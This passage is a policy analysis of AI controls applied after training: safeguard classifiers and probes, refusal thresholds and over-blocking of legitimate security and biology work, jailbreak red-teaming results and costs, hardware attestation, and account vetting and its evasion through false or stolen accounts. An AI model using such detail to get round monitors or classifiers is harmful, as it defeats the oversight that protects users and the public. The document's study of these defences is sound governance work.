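A developer can test only the uses it thinks of. Goemans and colleagues argue that outsiders often find better ways to build on a model after its release, and that once someone publishes a method, others can copy it easily. They cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in autumn 2025. Developers increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than what its absolute limit is. Goemans and colleagues still doubt that developers can anticipate everything.

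Each new participant can also defeat a control in a different way. Ansari considers users who split requests across accounts, people who fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, and hosts that lie about which model they are running. A rule that binds only the original developer does not directly constrain any of them.

This part of the argument and the part about context would hold even if inference scaling stopped. Together they are enough to show that training controls alone are insufficient.

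### Whether deployment should come first

In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) argues that regulators should focus oversight on what AI systems do after release, with testing beforehand as a baseline. Stoica compares this to criminal law, which punishes acts and assigns liability for harm, although anyone could commit a crime. Investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argue in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that rules on development would favour large companies over small ones. Both have a stake in the matter, since the firm invests in technology start-ups and Stoica co-founded several companies, including Databricks and Arena.

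Stoica's comparison with people is weakest where harm is severe and irreversible. Punishment deters people partly because they fear it, but a court cannot imprison a model or recall every copy of its weights. The law also limits some dangerous capabilities in advance, for example by controlling who may hold explosives.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives two further objections. First, during training a model might acquire a tendency to deceive people, which its users would have little chance of detecting or correcting. Second, rules on use can be more burdensome than rules on developers. A bill that Texas legislators considered in 2025 would have required businesses to assess the impact of AI in any decision materially affecting access to a job. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a firm might have had to write such an assessment just to advertise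 a vacancy on social media.

### The case for keeping training central

Training determines much of what later stages can get out of a model. Ruiloba Portilla's results support this, and so do the best-known agents. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that Big Sleep and similar systems used the most capable models available, or ones close to them. But they argue that as cheaper models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the most capable models still set the upper limit.

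Training also involves few organisations. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier companies in the US, while their products have hundreds of millions of users. However, measuring those companies' training computation gives regulators useful early notice only while progress comes from ever larger pretraining runs, and Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that this period was ending.

The strongest consideration is timing. Before release, a single company holds the weights and can retrain the model or decide not to publish it. Once the weights are public, it is too late to do either, even if someone discovers that the model is dangerous. A regulator that relies on observing harm in use may therefore get evidence only after losing its best chance to act.

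### Regulating the company

Some proposals regulate the developer as a whole rather than the model or its uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would cover any organisation that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. They argue that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. A training threshold would probably have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that was better at programming and mathematics than many larger ones.

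A company-level rule can also cover dangers that do not come from any single model, such as a rival stealing the developer's secret training methods or an employee sabotaging its safety systems. The rule could require the company to report important new capabilities at regular intervals, so regulators would not need to define when an altered model becomes a new one.

A company could try to evade company-level rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking law already treats companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, evasion would be obvious. They have no good answer if many smaller developers can build dangerous models. Goemans and colleagues add that company-level rules do little about open-weight models, and that licensing could protect established firms from competition.

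The idea has reached the US executive branch, which is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. The organisation's rules would have the force of law and bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts.

### Have controls moved, or have they been added?

Controls may have moved, with developers and governments relaxing the earlier ones as they build the later ones, or they may have been added while the earlier ones remain in force. These possibilities are easy to confuse because both involve new deployment controls.

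Changes in the law are the easiest evidence to check, and so far they suggest that controls are being added beyond training rather than moved away from it. A legislature would be moving control if it repealed its training thresholds while imposing duties on hosts. The US federal government did end its training-based reporting rule in 2025, but the EU has kept its threshold and gained the power to enforce it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the American advocacy group ARI, counts three US states with safety laws for frontier developers. It also says that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models, which is a control applied before public use begins.

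Most of the proposals also keep governance of models. Goemans and colleagues want it to be "complemented rather than replaced". Even Caparelli Piochi, who calls the older approach superseded, would put the new requirements into annexes to the EU's existing code for general-purpose models.

The best evidence of whether companies are replacing training controls with later ones, or adding to them, would come from testing successive models with the host's safeguards switched off. If each new model refused fewer harmful requests, or contained more dangerous facts that its developer had once filtered out, while the finished product stayed equally safe, the developer would be relying on later controls in place of earlier ones. If the models stayed as cautious as before without the safeguards, the later controls would be additions. Outsiders can run this test on a hosted model only if the developer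 or host gives them access without the safeguards.

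## Controls in the infrastructure that serves the model

The safeguards an outsider would need switched off for such a test are part of a series of checks. A host can act on a request before the model runs, while it produces an answer and after it finishes.

### One request through a host

Suppose the security tester's coding application sends a request to a hosted model. The table shows the request's path through the mechanisms that Ansari found in the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Hosts may order the steps differently or run several at once.

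| Step | What the host or application checks | What it can stop | Who sets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The key or login, and what that account may use | Requests without valid credentials, or for a model outside the account's permissions | Host; the customer divides access among its staff |
| Regional routing | The customer's country and chosen processing region | Service to unsupported countries, processing elsewhere | Host offers regions, customer chooses |
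| Rate limit | Requests and tokens in the current period | Anything above the quota | Host |
| Input check | The text of the request | The request, before the model runs | Host, application developer or both |
| Inference | Nothing separate; the model responds to its training and instructions | Whatever the model declines to do | Developer, through training; host and application, through instructions |
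| Output check | The answer | The answer, or the rest of it | Host, application developer or both |
| Tool permissions | The action the model proposes, and its details | Actions outside the permitted list | Mainly the application developer |
| Sandbox | Files and connections that a running tool tries to reach | Access beyond the sandbox | Whoever runs the tool |
| Record | Account, time and tokens used | Nothing at the time | Host, within the law and its contracts |
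| Suspension | The account's conduct | All further requests | Host |

Authentication ties a request to an account but reveals little about who sent it. Someone with a stolen key passes the check unless the customer has limited which network addresses can use the key, as OpenAI allows. Ansari distinguishes authentication from the "know your customer" duties of banks, which must establish who their clients are.

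Regional records show where the host admitted a request and where the host sent it, but they do not prove the location of the chip that processed it.

In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest usage tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its highest numbered tier allowed 4,000. Even the lowest tier would permit all 50 attempts in the earlier example within a minute, so ordinary quotas hardly hinder someone who wants help with a few tasks. They do more to limit bulk use, such as searching thousands of servers for flaws. Hosts already use quotas for billing, capacity and abuse prevention, so a regulator could require lower ones without anyone having to build new equipment.

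Tool permissions can depend on facts that aren't in the text of a request. An application developer could let a scanning tool connect only to addresses that the server's owner has approved. The tester could then scan those addresses, but the thief could not use the tool against anyone else's server. Companies more often leave sandboxes to the customer. Ansari found that OpenAI supplied a ready-made sandbox for agents, while the other three companies mostly gave customers guidance on building their own.

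The usage record counts the tokens a model uses for reasoning separately from those in its answer. A regulator could therefore use it to see how much inference an account is buying, which a training threshold cannot show. Suspension comes last and stops further inference, but it does not affect a program that the model has already written and the thief has saved.

### How a safeguard classifier works

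Many hosts run the input and output checks with safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that score a conversation for danger. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how to build one.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how researchers train a classifier using a written "constitution", a set of rules describing harmful and permitted content on a subject such as chemical weapons. A language model uses the rules to generate many artificial requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers train the classifier on these examples and a large pool of harmless text. If a new danger appears, they can revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

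That version used one classifier for requests and another for answers, but an answer can look harmless unless it is read with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which judges the two together. It checks the request, then rechecks the conversation as the model writes, and can stop the answer partway through.

Running a second language model over everything is expensive, and the exchange classifier cost half as much again as the pair it replaced. The final system cuts the cost by screening all traffic with a linear probe. As a language model produces each token, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. The probe combines them into a single score:

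score at token *t* = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*

Here *a*ₜ is the list of activations at that token, *w* is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a learned constant. A standard function converts the score into a probability of harm. The system averages scores over neighbouring tokens so one odd word does not block an answer.

The probe is difficult to train because each label applies to a whole conversation, and many harmful conversations open harmlessly. A simple training method would teach the probe to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful.

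A probe on an open model with 27 billion weights needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion weights, needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

When the probe's score is high enough, the system passes the exchange to a classifier adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It then combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

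The probe can be oversensitive because the traffic it flags only gets a closer look. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%, compared with 23% for the 2025 system.

### Where to set the threshold

The host has to choose the classifier score at which the system blocks an exchange. With any given classifier, a lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more legitimate ones. A better classifier can catch more harmful exchanges while blocking fewer legitimate ones.

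Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds using WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, typically choosing the score at which a classifier flagged 0.1% of the conversations. They then ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests.

This figure is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, including any harmful requests it caught. Suppose that 20 exchanges in a million are harmful and the system catches 18 of them. At a rate of 0.05%, it flags 500 exchanges, so 482 of the blocked exchanges are legitimate. When misuse is rare, most blocked exchanges will be legitimate even if the overall refusal rate is tiny.

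For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic accepted many more false alarms. When a classifier fires, the system usually passes the request to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing it. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It sorts computer security requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or copying out stolen data. The classifiers should block all of it.
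- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) or turning a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic expects to block this until it can better limit access to people it trusts.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but block a large fraction.
- **Benign use**, such as fixing known flaws or analysing logs. Any blocks here are errors or part of the safety margin.

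Fable 5's classifiers are likely to block both the tester and the thief, because the tester's work is penetration testing. Anthropic says that only context distinguishes the legitimate case from the harmful one.

Anthropic says that at launch the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US reported far more frequent blocks, even on terms central to routine defensive work. These accounts can both be true because the average covers all users, and only a few ask about security constantly. Anthropic acknowledges that the stricter classifier it added when it redeployed Fable 5 also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

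According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company began with an even wider margin in biology, launching the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In August it reported that biology questions were triggering the switch to the weaker model about 85% less often. Professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

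Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but it did not say how often harm was missed before or after the change. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

*BioFirewall* (2026) tested how language models handled a biosecurity screening task with 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign items. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the benign items, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18, so Opus was better at telling the two apart. These are single counts for each model, and they do not separate refusals by the model from blocks by a classifier.

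### What the tests have found

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, because a single one works on most harmful requests in a subject.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four successive designs, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

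| Design | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design and found no attack that answered all eight questions at that level of detail. The final design clearly costs less than the one before it, but the evidence that it is safer is weak. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce one or two high-risk attacks, and the testers found one. There is stronger evidence of improvement over the oldest design. Testers found eight high-risk attacks in about 993,000 attempts on the three newer designs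 combined, compared with about 19 expected at the oldest design's rate. However, the designs protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the rewards between rounds.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal figure of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system. That comparison may overstate the improvement, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

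Testers may fail to find a universal jailbreak even when one exists. The testers in the bounty programme also failed to find one that fully defeated the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme later succeeded, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

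The Institute has tested leading models since 2023, and their safeguards have become harder to defeat. The UK government reports that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the team had extracted hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The Institute reports such weaknesses to the companies, which try to fix them.

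Protection also varies by subject. Xander Davies, who leads that testing team, said that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for some other harmful content. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) also found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. Davies attributes gains in resistance to engineering effort, which suggests that a developer cannot expect a better model to be more resistant without that effort.

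*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compared companies directly. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, broke known jailbreaks into their component techniques, built a program to recombine those techniques, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It then estimated how much an attacker using the program would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

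*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 could be broken across every subject for $58, or in computer security alone for $24. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could also be broken for less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI tested each product as a whole, so these costs reflect refusal training as well as classifiers. They also assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models expertise multiplied the number of successful attacks about tenfold.

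An attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. This limits how much one careful host can achieve, at least where that model can be used to do the same damage as better-protected ones.

### Four companies, four kinds of filter

Ansari's comparison shows why it would be hard to write a rule requiring all hosts to filter dangerous outputs. A regulator might consider such a rule because FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found already has a known defence.

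| Company | Filter in its documentation | Who decides what it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Bedrock) | Guardrails, a paid layer that checks requests and answers | The customer chooses categories and thresholds |
| Anthropic | Checks on its own servers against its usage policy | Anthropic; the application receives a notice that the request was refused |
| OpenAI | A free moderation service that an application can call before or after using a model | The application developer decides whether to call it and what to do with the result |
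| Google (Vertex AI) | Four adjustable categories of harm, each with five threshold settings, plus some fixed filters | The customer for the adjustable categories, Google for the rest |

The table covers the main filters that each company offers or documents, and a company may run others. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also screens for high-risk subjects with a quick topic filter, followed by a check that uses more compute. Two companies may also filter the same content. Google applies its own classifier for suspected child sexual abuse material to images that customers send to Anthropic's models on Google's platform, in addition to Anthropic's checks.

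If a rule required hosts to offer a filter, Amazon and OpenAI could comply even if some of their customers never used it. If the rule required filters to be switched on, a customer might still choose a permissive threshold. A rule that fixed Google's categories and settings for everyone would be unclear when applied to Anthropic's servers, where customers have no such settings. If the rule applied to application developers instead, they would need controls that Anthropic does not give them.

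A regulator could instead specify the result and leave the design to each company. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard of this kind, which lists attacks a leading model should withstand, based on defences already in use. But a host could pass such a test by blocking every request about biology, so a workable standard would also have to limit refusals of legitimate requests, measured on the same system and at the same threshold. It would also have to define who is responsible when a customer can loosen the settings.

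### Inside the model and around it

Filters matter because the refusals trained into a model are not very reliable on their own. Anthropic tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, and it blocked only 14% of them. Adding classifiers raised that share substantially.

Controls around the model can also differ between customers with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The host can make this exception without retraining the model, and it can also remove a safeguard for everyone by changing settings.

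Whether a control survives a change to the model's weights depends on where the control runs. Trained refusals and gaps in knowledge are in the weights, so further training can remove them. Tool permissions and sandboxes run in the software that carries out the model's actions, while account suspension, rate limits and separate classifiers run on the host's systems. Each of these survives unless the person who changed the weights also controls the software or systems it runs on.

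A linear probe is hard to place in either group because it runs on the host's servers but reads the activations of one particular model. Cunningham and colleagues trained their final probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it was protecting. Further training changes a model's activations, so a host that offers fine-tuning would at least need to retest the probe on each altered model. A separate classifier that reads only text doesn't depend on the model's activations, but it uses much more compute.

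### Twenty mechanisms, fifteen in production

Hosts already have most of the equipment for these controls. Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy sorts twenty mechanisms by function:

- **Monitoring** (six) collects evidence, such as token counts and the region that served a request.
- **Verification** (seven) helps others judge whether claims about a system are true, for example through reports of safety tests.
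- **Enforcement** (seven) limits what a system does, through filters, quotas, sandboxes and suspension.

Ansari began with 27 candidates, kept those with both academic support and evidence from vendors, which could include a documented absence, and merged duplicates. Each of the remaining 20 received one of four ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | At least one major provider runs the commercial basis for it | 15 |
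| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 |
| Requires research and development | Key parts are missing, perhaps for five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | No working implementation | 1 |

The speculative mechanism would measure the energy each request uses, which none of the four companies offers. One near-term mechanism would classify a customer's work by recording which specialised parts of a model, called experts, each request activates. Hosts already generate this information but do not release it.

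The vendor evidence is the companies' own documentation, which Ansari saved in May 2026. The study examined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google feature by feature and Amazon less closely, mostly through keyword searches of a user guide of about 4,800 pages. The documentation shows that a company claims to offer a feature, but not how well the feature works or how many customers turn it on.

To check the ratings, Ansari had an engineer from outside the project rate seven of the twenty mechanisms without seeing the original scores. The two agreed on five, and the engineer was one step more cautious on the other two, signed tool calls and the inspection of a model's reasoning. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they didn't. With only seven items, changing a single rating would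 move the higher figure by about 0.13. The check modestly supports the ratings but doesn't show that they are precise.

A "deployable" rating means only that the commercial basis for a control exists. A regulator needs a control that works against people who resist it and that someone other than the host can verify. Reporting safety test results is rated deployable, although companies write the reports themselves and nobody can confirm cryptographically that a test took place as described. Part of the evidence for that rating is OpenAI's evaluation platform, which OpenAI had scheduled to shut down on 30 November 2026. Displaying a model's reasoning is also rated deployable, despite the doubts about its accuracy.

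Ansari rates the mechanisms separately against different opponents and finds none adequate against a state that runs its own servers. The fifteen are best read as measures a regulator could ask for soon, though most would still need a performance standard and a way to check compliance.

### Proving which model ran

Checking compliance is difficult because most of the evidence comes from the host. A user who gets a poor answer often cannot tell whether the host applied a filter, changed the model's instructions or ran a different model. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would make visible a previously hidden safeguard in Fable 5 that restricted help with developing leading language models. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

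Attestation would replace part of this trust with a proof from the hardware. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the machine's operator. In a simple version, it works as follows:

1. The host loads the model and the program that runs it into the protected area.
2. The hardware computes a hash of what the host loaded. A hash is a short string of digits that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the files.
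3. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key that only genuine chips of that type hold.
4. An outsider checks the signature, then compares the hash with that of the approved model.

If the hashes match, the machine loaded the same model that, for example, a regulator had tested. Any fine-tuning by the host after the test would change the hash. Attestation can therefore let the outsider detect a change to the weights that an output filter might miss, without reading any user's conversation.

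A matching hash doesn't show whether the model is safe. It covers a safeguard classifier only if the host also loaded the classifier into the protected area. A dishonest host could also attest one server and send most customers to another. Preventing this would require a certificate for every answer, tying it to the request, the weights and the hardware settings. Ansari rates such certificates as requiring research and development.

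Zero-knowledge proofs, an alternative that relies on mathematics instead of special hardware, get the same rating. They could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights or the user's request. But for leading models, producing the proof takes far too much computation to be commercially practical.

Basic attestation is closer to being available. Google and Amazon already sell protected environments, and Nvidia builds support for them into some of its AI chips, but none of the four companies in Ansari's study offered attestation through the service customers use to reach its models. Ansari rates basic attestation as near-term and attributes the delay to the companies' product decisions, since the technology already exists.

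Anthropic and Google already sign parts of a model's reasoning. When an application sends the reasoning back in a later request, the company's servers can detect whether anyone has altered it. This protects the company against tampering by its customers, but does not let customers check the company. Attestation would let them do so, provided they trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its signing keys. Ansari thinks a state might be able to compromise those keys.

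## Account rules: who may use a model, and for what

Attestation could prove which model answered a request, but not who sent it. Account policy sets who may hold an account and what they may use it for. Because these rules depend on the sender rather than the text, a provider can treat identical requests from two accounts differently.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows users to look for vulnerabilities in a computer system only with the owner's authorisation. A safeguard classifier cannot detect whether the owner has given it, so it may block someone who has broken no rule. Under the policy, a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

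The policy binds everyone who submits text to Claude, including customers of cloud companies and people using another firm's product. Some of its rules ban uses outright, such as developing weapons or running networks of fake accounts, while others set conditions. For example, a firm that uses Claude to screen job applicants must have a qualified person review each recommendation and tell the applicants that it used AI. Anthropic may receive the firm's requests, but it can't tell from them whether anyone reviewed the answers. Anthropic can also agree to different restrictions in contracts with government customers, so two customers using the same model may be under different rules.

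### Eligibility: place, age and identity

Anthropic publishes a list of the countries and regions where people may use its services, which leaves out Russia and China. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that the rule excludes three groups:

- people who are physically in an unsupported region;
- companies registered in one, and their employees wherever they work;
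- companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly.

A host can estimate a user's location from their network address, unless the user disguises it, but it has to ask about the user's employer and that employer's shareholders, or infer them from other evidence. Meduza, an independent Russian news organisation, compared the November list with the one from May and found them identical, although several Russian outlets reported in November that the ban on employees was new.

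Anthropic also limits its own Claude apps to adults. Users can prove their age through Yoti, an outside company, by photographing an identity document, using Yoti's own app or taking a selfie from which software estimates their age. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. The limit doesn't apply to the model itself, so other companies can build products for children on Claude if they follow extra guidelines.

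According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of "routine platform integrity checks". They photograph a physical government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, carries out the check and keeps the images.

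A successful check ties an account to a document and usually a face. It does not establish what the person wants the model for.

### From a warning to a ban

Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026. If the company suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the previous year's version let Anthropic act if it "learned" of a violation, and did not list warnings or limits among the responses.

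Suspicion is a reasonable standard for a warning, which does little harm to an honest user, but the new policy sets the same standard for closing an account. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the year's changes as clarifications, and the wording alone doesn't show whether the company now closes more accounts. Some changes loosened the rules. Rijo notes that Anthropic dropped a blanket ban on targeting voters with personalised messages and took automated news content off its list of high-risk uses.

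A user who thinks a ban is wrong can fill in an appeal form. Anthropic's Safeguards team, which enforces the policy, also reviews the appeals.

Complaints in October 2026 show how little a banned user may learn about the reason for a ban. Users wrote on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had blocked them as soon as they uploaded Russian passports for an identity check. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country. He said Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before the ban. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. One of them published a letter, apparently from Anthropic, which said that automated systems had found many signals of policy violations and that staff had confirmed them. It did not name a violation. Another user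 appealed without success.

Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them. Its published rules do not mention citizenship, and some people with Chinese passports passed the check although China is also an unsupported country. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans. The passport may have been one signal among others, such as earlier use from inside Russia or a Russian employer. Users could not tell from the letter what had led to their ban, so it was hard for them to write a useful appeal.

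### Trusted access: Glasswing and Daybreak

Developers can also use account rules to give vetted users capabilities that they withhold from everyone else, an arrangement called trusted access. Computer security is the main area for this so far, because the same skills are useful for both attack and defence.

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic named Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that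 the new organisations came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, telecoms and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

Glasswing selects organisations by how much damage an attack on their software could do. A small firm that tests other companies' defences would probably not qualify, however honest it is. Such users can apply to Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the program has had three levels of access since October and is open only to paying customers.

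OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software and checking repairs. Red also covers penetration testing and developing working attacks.

| Programme | Who can get in | What the developer looks at | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations that Anthropic selects | How much depends on their software; their own security | A Mythos model, for defensive work |
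| Cyber Verification Program | Paying Anthropic customers who apply | Whether the work has a legitimate purpose | Fewer blocks on security work, at three levels |
| Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Identity, intended use, risk, benefit to security generally | Fewer refusals from some general models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses only | The same, with stricter verification | Fewer refusals from more models, plus specialised security models |

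OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how an organisation gets access. An administrator applies, and Persona may ask for a "Know Your Business" check to confirm the organisation's identity. OpenAI then decides whether the organisation is eligible and suitable. After approval, the feature stays off until the administrator enables it for particular staff or projects. Staff who use OpenAI's coding application through a ChatGPT login must also switch it on before sending a request.

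OpenAI lists the factors it weighs but gives no threshold for approval, and it warns that buying a contract does not guarantee approval. In its newsletter, the security firm AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved for its programme within three hours. The firm infers from early cases that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a named organisation, such as published reports and conference talks.

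Some blocks remain even after a customer is approved. In a letter to one customer, Anthropic (2026) said it would keep blocking ransomware development regardless of the customer's status, and offered a form for reporting other blocks that seemed mistaken.

A developer can vet customers itself even when another company runs the servers. For example, AWS offers Daybreak models on Bedrock, but OpenAI has to approve each customer. Someone who uses Claude through Microsoft can link that account to an Anthropic account and apply to Anthropic directly.

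### How vetting separates the tester from the thief

The security firm would need Daybreak Red for the tester's work. The firm applies, passes the business check and has its administrator enable Red for the tester. The tester's request then reaches OpenAI from an approved account, and the model refuses less. The thief sends the same words from an ordinary account, where the standard safeguards apply. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so the thief would have to present a convincing business, which would leave a record.

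Suppose that one in 20 unvetted people who ask for this kind of help is a criminal, compared with one in 2,000 vetted people. The host can then justify a much looser classifier threshold for the vetted group, even though the text of their requests is no more informative.

Vetting still does not establish whether a server's owner agreed to the test, which is the fact that matters most. OpenAI approves firms rather than individual jobs. It requires users to stay within their authorisation, but its published procedure does not include asking the server's owner. A dishonest employee of an approved firm could therefore attack a server that nobody had hired the firm to test.

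The rules are also unclear for honest firms that sell security testing. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", yet it lets users test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation. A firm that tests its clients' systems seems to fall under both the exclusion and the permission. It may need OpenAI's separate partner programme, which, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, lets companies use the models in work for their own customers.

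If the thief steals the tester's login, vetting makes matters worse, because the thief gets the looser safeguards too. OpenAI tries to prevent this with stronger sign-in rules. Individuals with Blue access must own a physical security key and can no longer sign in with a password. Organisations with Red access must make staff sign in through a central company system. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. These measures would stop someone who had only copied a password or an API key, but perhaps not someone who had taken over the tester's computer.

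### Shared, resold and false accounts

Account rules depend on each account belonging to one identifiable person or organisation. If several people share a login, the host sees their conduct as one person's. The host may miss one user's misuse among the others' ordinary requests, or ban everyone for what one user did. Business accounts reduce this problem by giving each employee a separate login.

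Account rules are harder to enforce when a reseller opens accounts and charges its own customers to send requests through them. The host has the reseller's name and payment details but may know nothing about those customers, who could be in unsupported countries or already banned by the host. Anthropic's policy allows authorised resellers and forbids all others, including services that route other people's requests through a personal subscription. If Anthropic closes an unauthorised reseller's account, the reseller's honest customers also lose access, and the reseller can try to open a new account.

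An organization can also coordinate many false accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported attempts to copy Claude by distillation, which means training other models on its answers. It said three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the three laboratories are its competitors.

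The exchanges average fewer than 700 per account, which an honest programmer could easily reach. The individual requests need not be dangerous either, since someone copying a model's general ability would ask for ordinary code and reasoning. A classifier that looks for harmful text would find nothing, and a rule that judges each account separately would find little. The violation lies in what the accounts do together, so Anthropic's policy bans using multiple accounts to avoid detection, as well as training AI models on Claude's answers without permission.

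Identity checks would make such a campaign more expensive, because every account would need its own document and face. They would not prevent it, since people can sell or rent out accounts they have verified honestly. Banks have the same problem with "money mules", who let criminals move money through their accounts.

### The comparison with banks

Banks follow "know your customer" rules, which governments impose mainly to prevent money laundering. A bank confirms who the customer is, then establishes what activity is normal for them so it can spot unusual transactions. It examines riskier customers more closely. The blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* applies this scheme to Anthropic, treating offensive security work as the high-risk category that needs extra review. The checks are comparable, but the two systems differ in who sets and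 enforces the rules.

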